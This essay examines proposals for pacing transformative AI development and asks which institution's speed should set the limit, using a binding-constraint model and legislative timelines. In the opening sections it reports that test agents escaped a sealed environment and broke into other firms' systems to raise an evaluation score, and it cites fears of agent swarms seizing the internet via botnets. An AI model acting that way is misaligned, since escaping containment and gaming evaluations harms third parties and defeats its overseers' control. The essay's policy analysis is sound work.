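# Which institution should set the pace of transformative AI?

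## What would it mean to pace AI by the speed of institutions?

In debates about artificial intelligence, pacing means deliberately moderating how soon developers build AI systems of a given capability, without necessarily stopping them. The idea entered mainstream policy debate in 2026, when staff and executives at the leading AI companies began publicly calling for it. A common argument for pacing is that AI is improving faster than the people and institutions that have to deal with it can adjust. This suggests that AI should progress no faster than institutions can adapt. But a legislature, a court and a labor market adapt at very different speeds, and a limit that suits one may be far too strict or far too loose for another. Anyone who accepts the rule therefore still has to say which institution should set the pace of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much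 as the industrial revolution did.

### The open letter and Amodei's essays

In July 2026, employees of the companies building the most capable AI models published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everybody together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the purpose was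 to be able to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not request an immediate slowdown, propose a target speed or give a test for when to begin.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow down now for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was an incident at OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed test environment onto the internet and broke into the systems of other firms, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried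 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

People have proposed slowing AI since at least 2023. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time, as the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers spend it on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend). A rule that ties AI to the speed of an institution, such as a legislature, therefore achieves little if the institution spends the extra time on something else.

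Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline adds mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

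Amodei insists that none of this is a pause, which the November essay calls both infeasible and undesirable. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, makes the same distinction in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He describes a pause as halting progress and then resuming it later, perhaps in a worse position. Pacing means choosing a speed, which can be faster when security and resilience are in good shape and slower when they are not.

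Pacing AI can include pausing it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, defines pacing the frontier as moderating when developers in a particular jurisdiction build AIs that exceed a specified level of capability. A pause is the slowest pace under that definition, and a temporary pause is the first policy option the paper lists. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China before negotiating an international slowdown. People who favor pacing can therefore disagree about whether developers should build next year's models at all.

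### Three ways to slow AI

Leicht sorts the mechanisms into three types, and thinks that sustainable pacing would combine them in sequence.

Input limits restrict the resources that go into AI development, above all computing power. For example, Lifland and colleagues suggest that a company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on external inference (running finished models for customers) and another 25% on safety research whose code and outputs it publishes. That would leave about 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. Leicht grants that such limits are easy to measure and agree to, but suspects that companies could also game them fairly easily.

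Safety gates are standards that a developer has to meet before going further. Pachocki has proposed one based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text before the later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

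A gate can also be a ceiling on risk. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month, meaning roughly the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. A constant risk of 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year, so the figure would make sense only for a short and dangerous period, or as a ceiling that companies stay far below. The AI Futures Project has since argued against starting with gates of this kind.

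Speed limits cap how much AI can progress in a given period. Under Amodei's version, a company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A stricter variant from Lifland and colleagues would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

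Each mechanism contains a number that somebody has to pick. Justifying 60 days rather than 10 or 600 requires a standard for how fast is too fast, and the proposals differ on that standard much more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### What has to keep up with AI?

For each proposal, the table lists what AI must not outpace and who would slow it down. It includes a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on a podcast after the July incident that society may need time to "harden" around new levels of capability.

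| Proposal | What has to keep up | Who would apply the brake |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Understanding and control of AI systems, security measures, oversight | Left open; the US government would support work on the tools |
| Amodei | Risk prevention, chiefly alignment and safeguards; also public deliberation | Companies at first, then governments, with evaluators checking |
| Lifland and colleagues | Whatever keeps existential risk low | Government, with third-party auditors |
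| Leicht | "Our institutions", cyberdefenders, technical oversight | Government |
| Pachocki, in Kaplan's account | Each company's ability to understand and monitor its models | Each company |
| Altman, in Axios | Society at large | Left open |

One of these standards can be met while another is not. Suppose alignment research goes very well and evaluators can confirm it. Risk prevention has then kept up, and Amodei's main condition is met, even if Congress has passed no law on AI and several million people are looking for new work. Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that more time for public deliberation would be good. But the September essay describes deliberation as a further benefit of slowing down and includes no test of whether the public has deliberated enough.

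Lifland and colleagues note that there are many reasons to want pacing, but their post deals only with minimizing existential risk. A policy could fully meet their standard while courts and employers struggled.

Leicht comes closest to a standard based on institutions themselves, since the essay's stated reason for slowing down is that further acceleration would overwhelm them. But its examples involve groups that work at different speeds. Cyberdefenders may still be struggling to respond to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, when an open-source equivalent appears. Passing a bill may take longer than a model generation. A great deal can go wrong between two quarterly reports to a regulator, and human safety experts may lose track of AI systems that rapidly build their own successors. A pace slow enough for cyberdefenders could still be much too fast for legislators,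 and Leicht does not say which group's speed should set the standard.

Nor does anyone else in the table, though several discuss at length who should have the power to slow AI development. The political scientist David Karpf raised this question in objecting to Amodei's September plan, which compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them, and that the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. The November essay partly addresses this objection. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei wants the government to have the power to block both commercial releases and internal training, and wants a "qualified agency" to have discretion to lengthen the waiting period substantially. Lotz reports that Amodei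 would also leave states free to go further than federal law in most areas, which could give more than one authority the power to slow development.

Deciding who acts leaves open whose unreadiness should count as a reason to act. A qualified agency with the power to extend 60 days to 200 would still need to know whether something like a court backlog justifies doing so.

### Five institutions and two kinds of bottleneck

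An institution here means any organisation or social system that must adjust to AI. Five are plausible candidates for setting the pace. Legislatures write the statutes that permit, forbid or tax what AI companies and their customers do. Courts decide who is liable when AI causes harm, applying existing law until legislatures update it. Security agencies test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and organise defenses against them. Labor markets, which nobody runs, move workers out of jobs that AI takes over and into others. Professional licensing determines who may practise medicine, law and similar occupations, and therefore how much of that work AI may do.

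People call all these kinds of institutions bottlenecks, but the word has two meanings, and only one gives a reason to slow AI. Amodei distinguishes them in the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and can be a bottleneck on AI's benefits. A drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and Amodei expects AI to produce so many candidates that they will jam it. Patients wait longer than they need to, and some die waiting. Slowing AI would not help them, because it would shorten the queue without increasing the number of drugs the FDA approves. The remedy is to reform the FDA, as Amodei proposes.

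A pacing rule is about the other kind of bottleneck, an institution that must be ready if people are to avoid harm. Amodei's template is the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. If a new AI model can help someone build a biological weapon, somebody has to discover this and put safeguards in place before the model is widely available. When the testers fall behind, harm can happen before the safeguards are ready, and slower AI development shortens the time people are exposed.

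The same body can belong to either kind, depending on its legal powers. An agency that can hold a product back until it has finished its tests, such as the FDA, will cause delay when it is overloaded. It may also start approving products without proper checks, in which case its formal powers no longer protect the public. An agency that can only watch and advise will let harm through. To judge a slow institution, one therefore has to know what happens to the public while it catches up.

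### What a pacing rule would slow

Development means building a more capable model, and deployment means putting it to use, whether inside or outside the company that built it. The two are easy to confuse because companies have usually released new models soon after building them, but institutions differ in which one concerns them. Labor markets react to deployment, since an unused model displaces no workers. A security agency may be concerned as soon as a dangerous model exists, because someone could steal a copy or the model could act harmfully during internal tests.

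The choice of mechanism depends on this. The temporary pause that Lifland and colleagues describe could work by making companies spend all their computing power on external inference. Development of better models would stop, while deployment of existing ones would continue and probably expand, because it would receive the computing power previously used for development. That might be a great relief to people trying to work out how to control the next generation of AI, but it could well be bad for workers whose jobs today's models can already do.

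Deployment inside a company can also speed up development, because a company that uses a better model for AI research gets the next model sooner. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay only this use of a new model, to slow the development of later models.

A pacing rule turns a measure of institutions' readiness into a permitted rate of AI progress. The weakest-link rule sets the pace at what the least ready relevant institution can handle. The weighted-average rule sets it at the average of what the relevant institutions can handle, weighted by their importance. The gravest-risk rule sets it at what the institution guarding against the worst and least reversible harm can handle, and leaves the others to manage as they can. An average is never lower than its lowest input, so the weighted-average rule permits a pace at least as fast as the weakest-link rule. The gravest-risk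 rule sets the same pace as the weakest-link rule only when the institution guarding against the worst harm is also the least ready.

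## When does an institution limit the pace, and when is it merely slow?

Each of the three rules depends on what an institution can handle, and slowness alone is a poor guide to that. Amodei's June essay compares AI and politics to the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard, a talking tree, takes a day to say hello to another tree, so the hobbits can hardly rouse him in time to defend his forest. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei expects AI to change beyond recognition in that time. But how much a legislature's slowness matters depends on how often AI requires a new statute. If every new generation of models required one, a legislature that took three years over each statute would fall far behind. If only one generation in ten did, the same legislature could keep up with a new generation roughly every four months.

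Institutional lag is the time an institution takes to complete one adjustment after the need for it arises. Load is the average number of adjustments that each new generation of models requires of the institution. Multiplying lag by load gives the time needed per generation. For the legislature that takes three years per adjustment and has to make one adjustment every ten generations, this is 3.6 months.

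### Binding constraints, slack and shadow prices

Suppose a government wants the most beneficial pace of AI progress at which no institution falls behind. Each institution then limits the pace to what it can keep up with. The binding constraint is the limit that, if loosened, would allow a faster pace. An institution has slack if it could cope with a faster pace than the permitted one. The shadow price of a constraint is how much the best achievable outcome improves when the government loosens it by one unit.

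In symbols, let g be the pace, in generations of models per month, and let B(g) be the benefit of that pace. The government's problem is to

maximise B(g), subject to g × loadᵢ × lagᵢ ≤ 1 for every institution i.

If tᵢ is the time needed per generation (loadᵢ × lagᵢ), the condition becomes g ≤ 1/tᵢ, which means new generations must arrive at least tᵢ months apart.

Setting the limit at 1 in this condition assumes that the institution can handle one adjustment at a time. In queueing theory, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays (Little, 2011, *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*). Adjustments arrive at a rate of g × load and each takes one lag to complete, so g × load × lag is the average number in progress.

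An institution can be slow and still have a large capacity, because many institutions can handle several adjustments at once. A security agency that hires a second team of testers may still take 9 months over each adjustment, but the number it can handle at once rises from 1 to 2, so it can keep up with twice as many. In one of Little's illustrations, a wine cellar receives ten bottles a month and keeps each for five years, so it holds 600 bottles on average. The five years cause no trouble as long as the cellar has room for 600.

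The standard way to solve such a problem attaches a number λᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. These multipliers are the shadow prices, as the lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain. None of them can be negative, and at the best pace they satisfy

B′(g) = λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + … and λᵢ × (1 − g × tᵢ) = 0 for every institution i.

The term in brackets is the institution's slack. The condition that each product of shadow price and slack must be zero is called complementary slackness. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive it in *Convex Optimization* for a broad class of problems, which includes this one as long as each increase in pace brings no more benefit than the one before. If an institution's slack is positive, its shadow price must be zero, and a small improvement in that institution gains nothing. If only one institution binds, its shadow price is B′(g), the additional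 benefit of a slightly faster pace, divided by the time it needs per generation.

The shadow prices can all be zero. Suppose the best pace, for reasons such as the cost of computing power, is one generation of AI every two years, and every institution could cope with one a year. Then no institution limits the pace, however slow some of them are. Anyone who wants to set AI's pace by the speed of institutions has to argue that at least one of them would fall behind at the pace AI would otherwise take.

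### Factories and poor countries

Factory managers know a version of this idea as the theory of constraints, which the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt popularised in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. *Theory of constraints* (Blackstone, 2001) reviews its spread from production scheduling to supply chains, marketing and sales. Suppose one machine in a factory cuts 60 doors an hour and the next paints 40. A faster cutter would not increase output, because the extra doors would pile up in front of the painting machine. Goldratt's method uses the bottleneck's speed to set the pace at which raw material enters the factory.

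The factory analogy fails in one respect. Every door has to go through the painting machine, so a factory that makes doors faster than the machine can paint them just has to store the unpainted ones. But an AI model can go into use before anyone has tested it, so building models faster than a security agency can test them may do far more harm than a backlog of doors.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, used the mathematics of multipliers to advise the governments of developing countries, which typically face bad roads, high taxes, poor schools and other problems they cannot fix all at once. They recommend starting with the problem that has the largest multiplier, meaning the one whose easing would bring the largest gain, which need not be the largest problem. Abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may gain a country almost nothing if firms there see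 little worth investing in. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country, where there is hardly any aircraft industry for the tax to hold back. A five-year lag can likewise be unimportant if there is little for it to hold back.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The table applies the model to the five institutions. The lags and loads are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The last column gives the share of each institution's capacity in use when a new generation arrives every 9 months.

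| Institution | Lag (months) | Load | Time needed per generation (months) | Capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 36 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 80% |
| Courts | 48 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 53% |
| Security agencies | 9 | 1 | 9 | 100% |
| Labor markets | 60 | 0.1 | 6 | 67% |
| Professional licensing | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 33% |

If a faster pace is always better as long as everyone keeps up, the best pace is one generation every 9 months, or 1.33 a year. Security agencies set this limit, even though they adjust the fastest and labor markets are the slowest by a wide margin. The agencies must adjust to every generation, while only one in ten creates a new wave of displaced workers for labor markets to absorb. Halving the labor-market lag from 60 months to 30 would therefore not change the permitted pace, and the lag could grow to 90 months before it slowed the pace.

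If the benefit is proportional to the pace and measured in generations per year, the shadow price of the security agencies' constraint is 12 divided by 9, or about 1.33. A 10% increase in the agencies' capacity would permit about 0.13 more generations a year, while the same increase in any other institution's capacity would not raise the pace.

If the agencies cut their lag from 9 months to 6, they could cope with a new generation every 6 months, but the permitted interval would fall only to 7.2 months, because the legislature would then be the limit. The last 1.2 months of the improvement would have no effect. Cutting the lag by a third raises the agencies' capacity by half, from 1.33 generations a year to 2, so going by the shadow price, the gain would be 0.67 generations a year. The actual gain would be 0.33. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that, in general, a shadow price puts an upper limit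 on the gain from loosening a constraint and gives the exact rate of gain only for small changes.

Further progress would require a faster legislature and would hit another limit at 6 months. At that point the security agencies and the labor markets would both be at full capacity, so speeding up only one of them would not help.

An institution's load matters as much as its lag. With the security lag back at 9 months, doubling the legislature's load from 0.2 to 0.4 means that two generations in five require a new law. The legislature then needs 14.4 months per generation and becomes the binding constraint, although it works no more slowly than before. The switch happens at a load of 0.25. Two people who agree on how long Congress takes to pass a law may therefore disagree about which institution limits the pace, because one thinks every fifth generation of models requires a new law and the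 other thinks every third one does.

These ceilings slow AI only if somebody enforces a pacing rule. Without one, AI keeps advancing and the overloaded institutions accumulate a backlog. If a new generation arrives every 6 months, the security agencies face six adjustments over three years and complete four of them. The legislature passes one statute for every 1.2 needed, and labor markets only just keep up. The security agencies and the legislature are both falling behind, but under a rule that let no institution fall behind, only the security agencies would set the pace, because any interval long enough for them is more than long enough for the legislature. So evidence that an institution is struggling at today's pace is not enough to show that it should set the limit.

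### Three questions to ask about a slow institution

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for real institutions. The model does, however, suggest three questions that one can ask without them:

1. Does AI progress add to this institution's work?
2. What harm follows if the institution falls behind?
3. Would a faster institution permit a faster pace?

An institution should limit the pace only if AI progress adds to its work, serious harm follows when it falls behind, and speeding up the institution would let AI progress faster. Amodei's case for slowing down in September is in effect that risk prevention meets all three conditions.

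Asking whether AI progress creates an institution's work rules out many irrelevant delays. Congress may take years to renew a farm bill, but new AI models do not create the need for one. The kind of AI progress that creates the work also matters. Labor markets react to deployment, so for them g should arguably stand for the pace of deployment.

An institution should count as a limit on the pace of AI only if its falling behind causes harm. The FDA, for example, should not count if overloading it only delays AI's benefits. Where falling behind does cause harm, the amount matters too. The model forbids every overload, but a government could reasonably tolerate a small one. In the example, ignoring the security agencies' limit would raise the pace from 1.33 to 1.67 generations a year, at which point the legislature would become the limit. Giving up that extra third of a generation a year is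 worthwhile if untested models could help somebody start an epidemic, but not if the worst outcome is delayed paperwork.

The hardest thing to establish is whether a faster institution would permit a faster pace. Rodrik suggests several ways of detecting a binding constraint on economic growth. Whatever is scarce should be expensive, so a country short of finance should have high interest rates. We should also see people trying to get around the constraint, for example by enforcing contracts themselves where they cannot rely on courts.

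These signs apply only partly to AI. A binding constraint on growth is already slowing growth, and its effects show up in prices and behavior. An overloaded institution does not slow AI unless there is a pacing rule, so the better evidence is a growing backlog of unfinished adjustments, together with an estimate of which institution's backlog would be the last to stop growing as AI slowed.

Another of Rodrik's principles is that a constant cannot explain a change. Suppose courts took four years to settle a new legal question in 2016 and still take four years today. Their slowness cannot by itself explain a problem that first appeared in 2026. Something else must have changed, probably the number of new questions AI raises for the courts.

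Rodrik concedes that nobody can be sure of having found the binding constraint, but still considers the exercise useful because people who recommend a reform have to say which constraint they think binds and what evidence they have. It seems fair to ask the same of people who want to slow AI until a particular institution is ready.

Schooling in developing countries shows how a government can spend heavily on something that isn't limiting growth, or fail to ease the constraint that is. Santos and Hani report in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but that incomes did not, on average, rise as a result. Ghana was ahead of Thailand in schooling, yet its income per person stagnated while Thailand's boomed.

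Santos and Hani also cite research on ten developing countries. In six of them, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. Many governments had apparently added years of schooling without adding much skill, so the disappointing results do not prove that skill was plentiful and something else was holding these economies back, though that remains one explanation. A legislature could likewise make the mistake of holding twice as many hearings on AI without passing any more laws.

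### Limits of the model

The load that each generation of models places on institutions is hard to measure. Deciding whether a new model requires a new statute is partly a political judgment, and generations vary in size. If companies responded to a pacing rule by releasing half as many models, each twice as large an advance, the load per generation might double and the institutions would be no better off.

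Average lags understate delays because when adjustments take unpredictable amounts of time, or are needed in bunches, some have to wait for others. In a standard approximation from queueing theory, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. This factor is 4 at 80% of capacity and 19 at 95%, and it grows without limit as u approaches 100%. One generation every 9 months would put the security agencies at 100%, with no spare capacity for a difficult case. Keeping them at 80% would require about 11 months between generations.

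Institutions also depend on one another, but the model treats their loads as independent. Hausmann and colleagues warn that fixing one problem can aggravate another. For example, if a country protects its manufacturers with tariffs, cutting the tariff on their components makes a favored industry even more profitable and can leave the country worse off. Similarly, a faster legislature might pass more AI statutes, and each would bring disputes over its meaning. If this doubled the courts' load from 0.1 to 0.2, the courts would need 9.6 months per generation and become the binding constraint. Speeding up the legislature would then have lowered the permitted pace.

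## How quickly can legislatures respond to AI?

The worked example assumed that a legislature takes 36 months to make each adjustment. Real lags range from a few weeks to more than seven years, partly because people measure them to different endpoints. Somebody has to notice a problem and propose a bill, legislators have to pass it, the law has to come into force, and officials have to start enforcing it. For some rules in the European Union's AI Act, most of the delay comes after the final vote, although complaints about slow lawmaking usually concern the time before it.

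### The EU AI Act from 2020 to 2028

Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The two 2025 dates come from Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the date enforcement started comes from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Stage | Date | Months after the proposal |
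|---|---|---|
| EU leaders ask the Commission to define high-risk AI | October 2020 | 7 before |
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Council gives final approval | 21 May 2024 | 37 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
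| AI Office can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside products apply | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and negotiators added rules for such models to the existing bill. Final approval came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, about half as long as the whole Act took. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce those rules until 44 months after the release.

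The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for systems inside products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both, and this time the EU took only about eight months to change the law. Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the amendment entered into force, six days before the first of the old deadlines. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negotiators gave this part of the package priority because the deadline was approaching.

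One reason for the postponement was to give the EU's standardisation committee, which had fallen behind, time to finish the technical standards that tell companies how to comply (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). National governments were also late. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, according to European Parliament research cited by 高 in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

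The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic disclosed similar breaches by Claude. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. According to Bloomberg's sources, in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

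It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October. If the exemption applies, the EU may need to amend the Act again to address a danger that became prominent about two years after the Act entered into force.

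### California's second attempt

California went from a failed bill to a working law much faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

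Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the experts reported in June, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

SB 53 is narrower, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and protecting employees who report dangers. Amodei, whose company supported SB 53 but had mixed views on SB 1047, argues in the June essay that a transparency law was the right choice while the form of the risks was still unclear. Given a fixed list of safety requirements, a company may spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, though it could revise that policy without a vote. These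 laws regulate Amodei's company, but a legislator with no stake in the industry would face the same problem.

By June 2026 Amodei considered transparency laws insufficient and wanted mandatory testing. By the end of November, an expert report commissioned by Newsom had recommended that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest companies, and that there be a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months. The year after the veto probably gave California a better-designed law, but one that would soon need additions.

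### Congress with and without an emergency

At the end of November 2026, binding federal safety rules for the developers of the most capable models were still only proposals. Kornbluh, a former US ambassador who campaigns for stricter AI rules, lists several. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban recursive self-improvement. A proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require the biggest companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models. A bill from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would require companies to report safety incidents and would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. The executive branch, by contrast, had intervened in model releases in June 2026 under powers it already had.

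Congress has passed narrower AI legislation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Senators introduced it in June 2024, and President Trump signed it eleven months later, on 19 May 2025. Online platforms then had another year to set up a process for removing such images. The law therefore took full effect nearly two years after it was introduced, even though the harm was easy to understand and hardly anyone defended it.

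Legislatures can pass laws within weeks in an emergency. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The final bill appeared in the House on 23 October. The House passed it the next day by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate passed it the day after that by 98 to 1.

The CARES Act of 2020, which provided about $2.2 trillion in relief during the COVID-19 pandemic, was faster still. The Senate passed it 96 to 0 on 25 March, the House approved it by voice vote on 27 March, and President Trump signed it that day, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. The lag is 66 days if counted from the announcement of the first US case on 21 January, so even in an emergency the figure depends on when one thinks the need arose.

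When Congress passed the PATRIOT Act and the CARES Act, nearly all members agreed that it had to act at once, so party leaders could skip most of the usual committee work. Both laws also drew heavily on existing proposals or institutions. The Justice Department had sought some of the PATRIOT Act's powers before the September 11 attacks. The CARES Act sent money through the tax agency, state unemployment offices and banks, which already had systems for making payments. A law requiring safety testing of AI models would have much less to build on.

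Scrutiny suffered in both cases. In 2001, the House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more restrained surveillance bill, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to what the administration wanted, and many members had little time to read it. Congress set expiry dates for many of the new powers so that it would have to reconsider them, then made most of them permanent in 2006. The government later used one section to justify collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the section did not authorise this, and Congress ended the programme the following month, more than 13 years after passing the Act.

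The harm from haste in 2020 was mostly financial. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration estimated in 2023 that potentially fraudulent borrowers had received over $200 billion in pandemic loans, including some made under later laws that extended the programmes. The agency itself put the fraud at about $36 billion. Slower checks would have saved money, although some businesses might have closed while waiting.

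A legislature's lag varies, largely with political pressure, which makes it hard to use the lag to set a pace for AI. Congress acted within weeks when thousands of people had died or the economy was shutting down, but pacing AI is meant to avoid comparable disasters. A planner who expects Congress to act that quickly is assuming that a warning will be terrible enough to prompt action and early enough to be useful. The breaches of July 2026 were alarming but hurt nobody, and four months later Congress had bills but had not enacted any of them.

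### Would an earlier start help?

Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which a large group of experts wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. A law can therefore be out of date by the time it takes effect. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve models by giving them more computing power when they answer questions. A model can then become more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

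The report calls the resulting problem an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait for firm evidence leave people exposed. Amodei thinks that AI companies and safety advocates were cautious about early legislation for several years and that policy in June 2026 was at least a year behind the technology.

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, uses a simulation to estimate the value of acting early. It models AI adoption and regulatory coverage as S-shaped curves rising from 0 to 1, and defines the social burden as the area between them wherever AI is ahead. In the baseline, which Kim takes from the EU AI Act, regulation reaches 10% coverage 1.67 years after ChatGPT's release and 90% two years after that. In the simulation, starting a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2%, while halving the two-year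 rollout cuts it by only 30.3%. Kim concludes that legislators should introduce preliminary rules or guidelines early rather than wait for a flawless law.

The two-to-one advantage follows almost entirely from how Kim defines the curves. If L is the time until regulation starts and D is the length of the rollout, regulation reaches 50% coverage at

L + D/2.

Shortening L by a year moves this midpoint a year earlier, and shortening D by a year moves it six months earlier. The area between two such curves is roughly the distance between their midpoints, which is 1.67 years in the baseline. Dividing each shift by 1.67 years gives a predicted reduction in the area, before running the simulation, of about 60% for L and 30% for D.

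The result also depends on the rollout time, which the EU has since changed. Kim used two years, the time the Act originally allowed before most of its rules applied. The last high-risk rules will now apply four years after the Act entered into force. With a four-year rollout, halving the rollout time moves the midpoint by a full year, as much as starting a year earlier does, and most of the advantage of an early start disappears. Kim also measures time from ChatGPT's release, which came 19 months after the Commission proposed the Act.

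Kim says the figures illustrate structural trends and are not precise predictions. That seems right, and it limits what a legislator can learn from them. The model shows that delays before and after a law passes both leave people exposed. But it assumes an early law is as good as a late one, so it can't be used to judge whether SB 1047 in 2024 would have been better than SB 53 in 2025. It also leaves out the downsides of speeding up either stage.

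### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

International bodies can be much slower than national legislatures. Members of a UN convention on conventional weapons decided in 2013 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and they first met on the subject in 2014. They did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026 (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Countries would then have to adopt and ratify any treaty.

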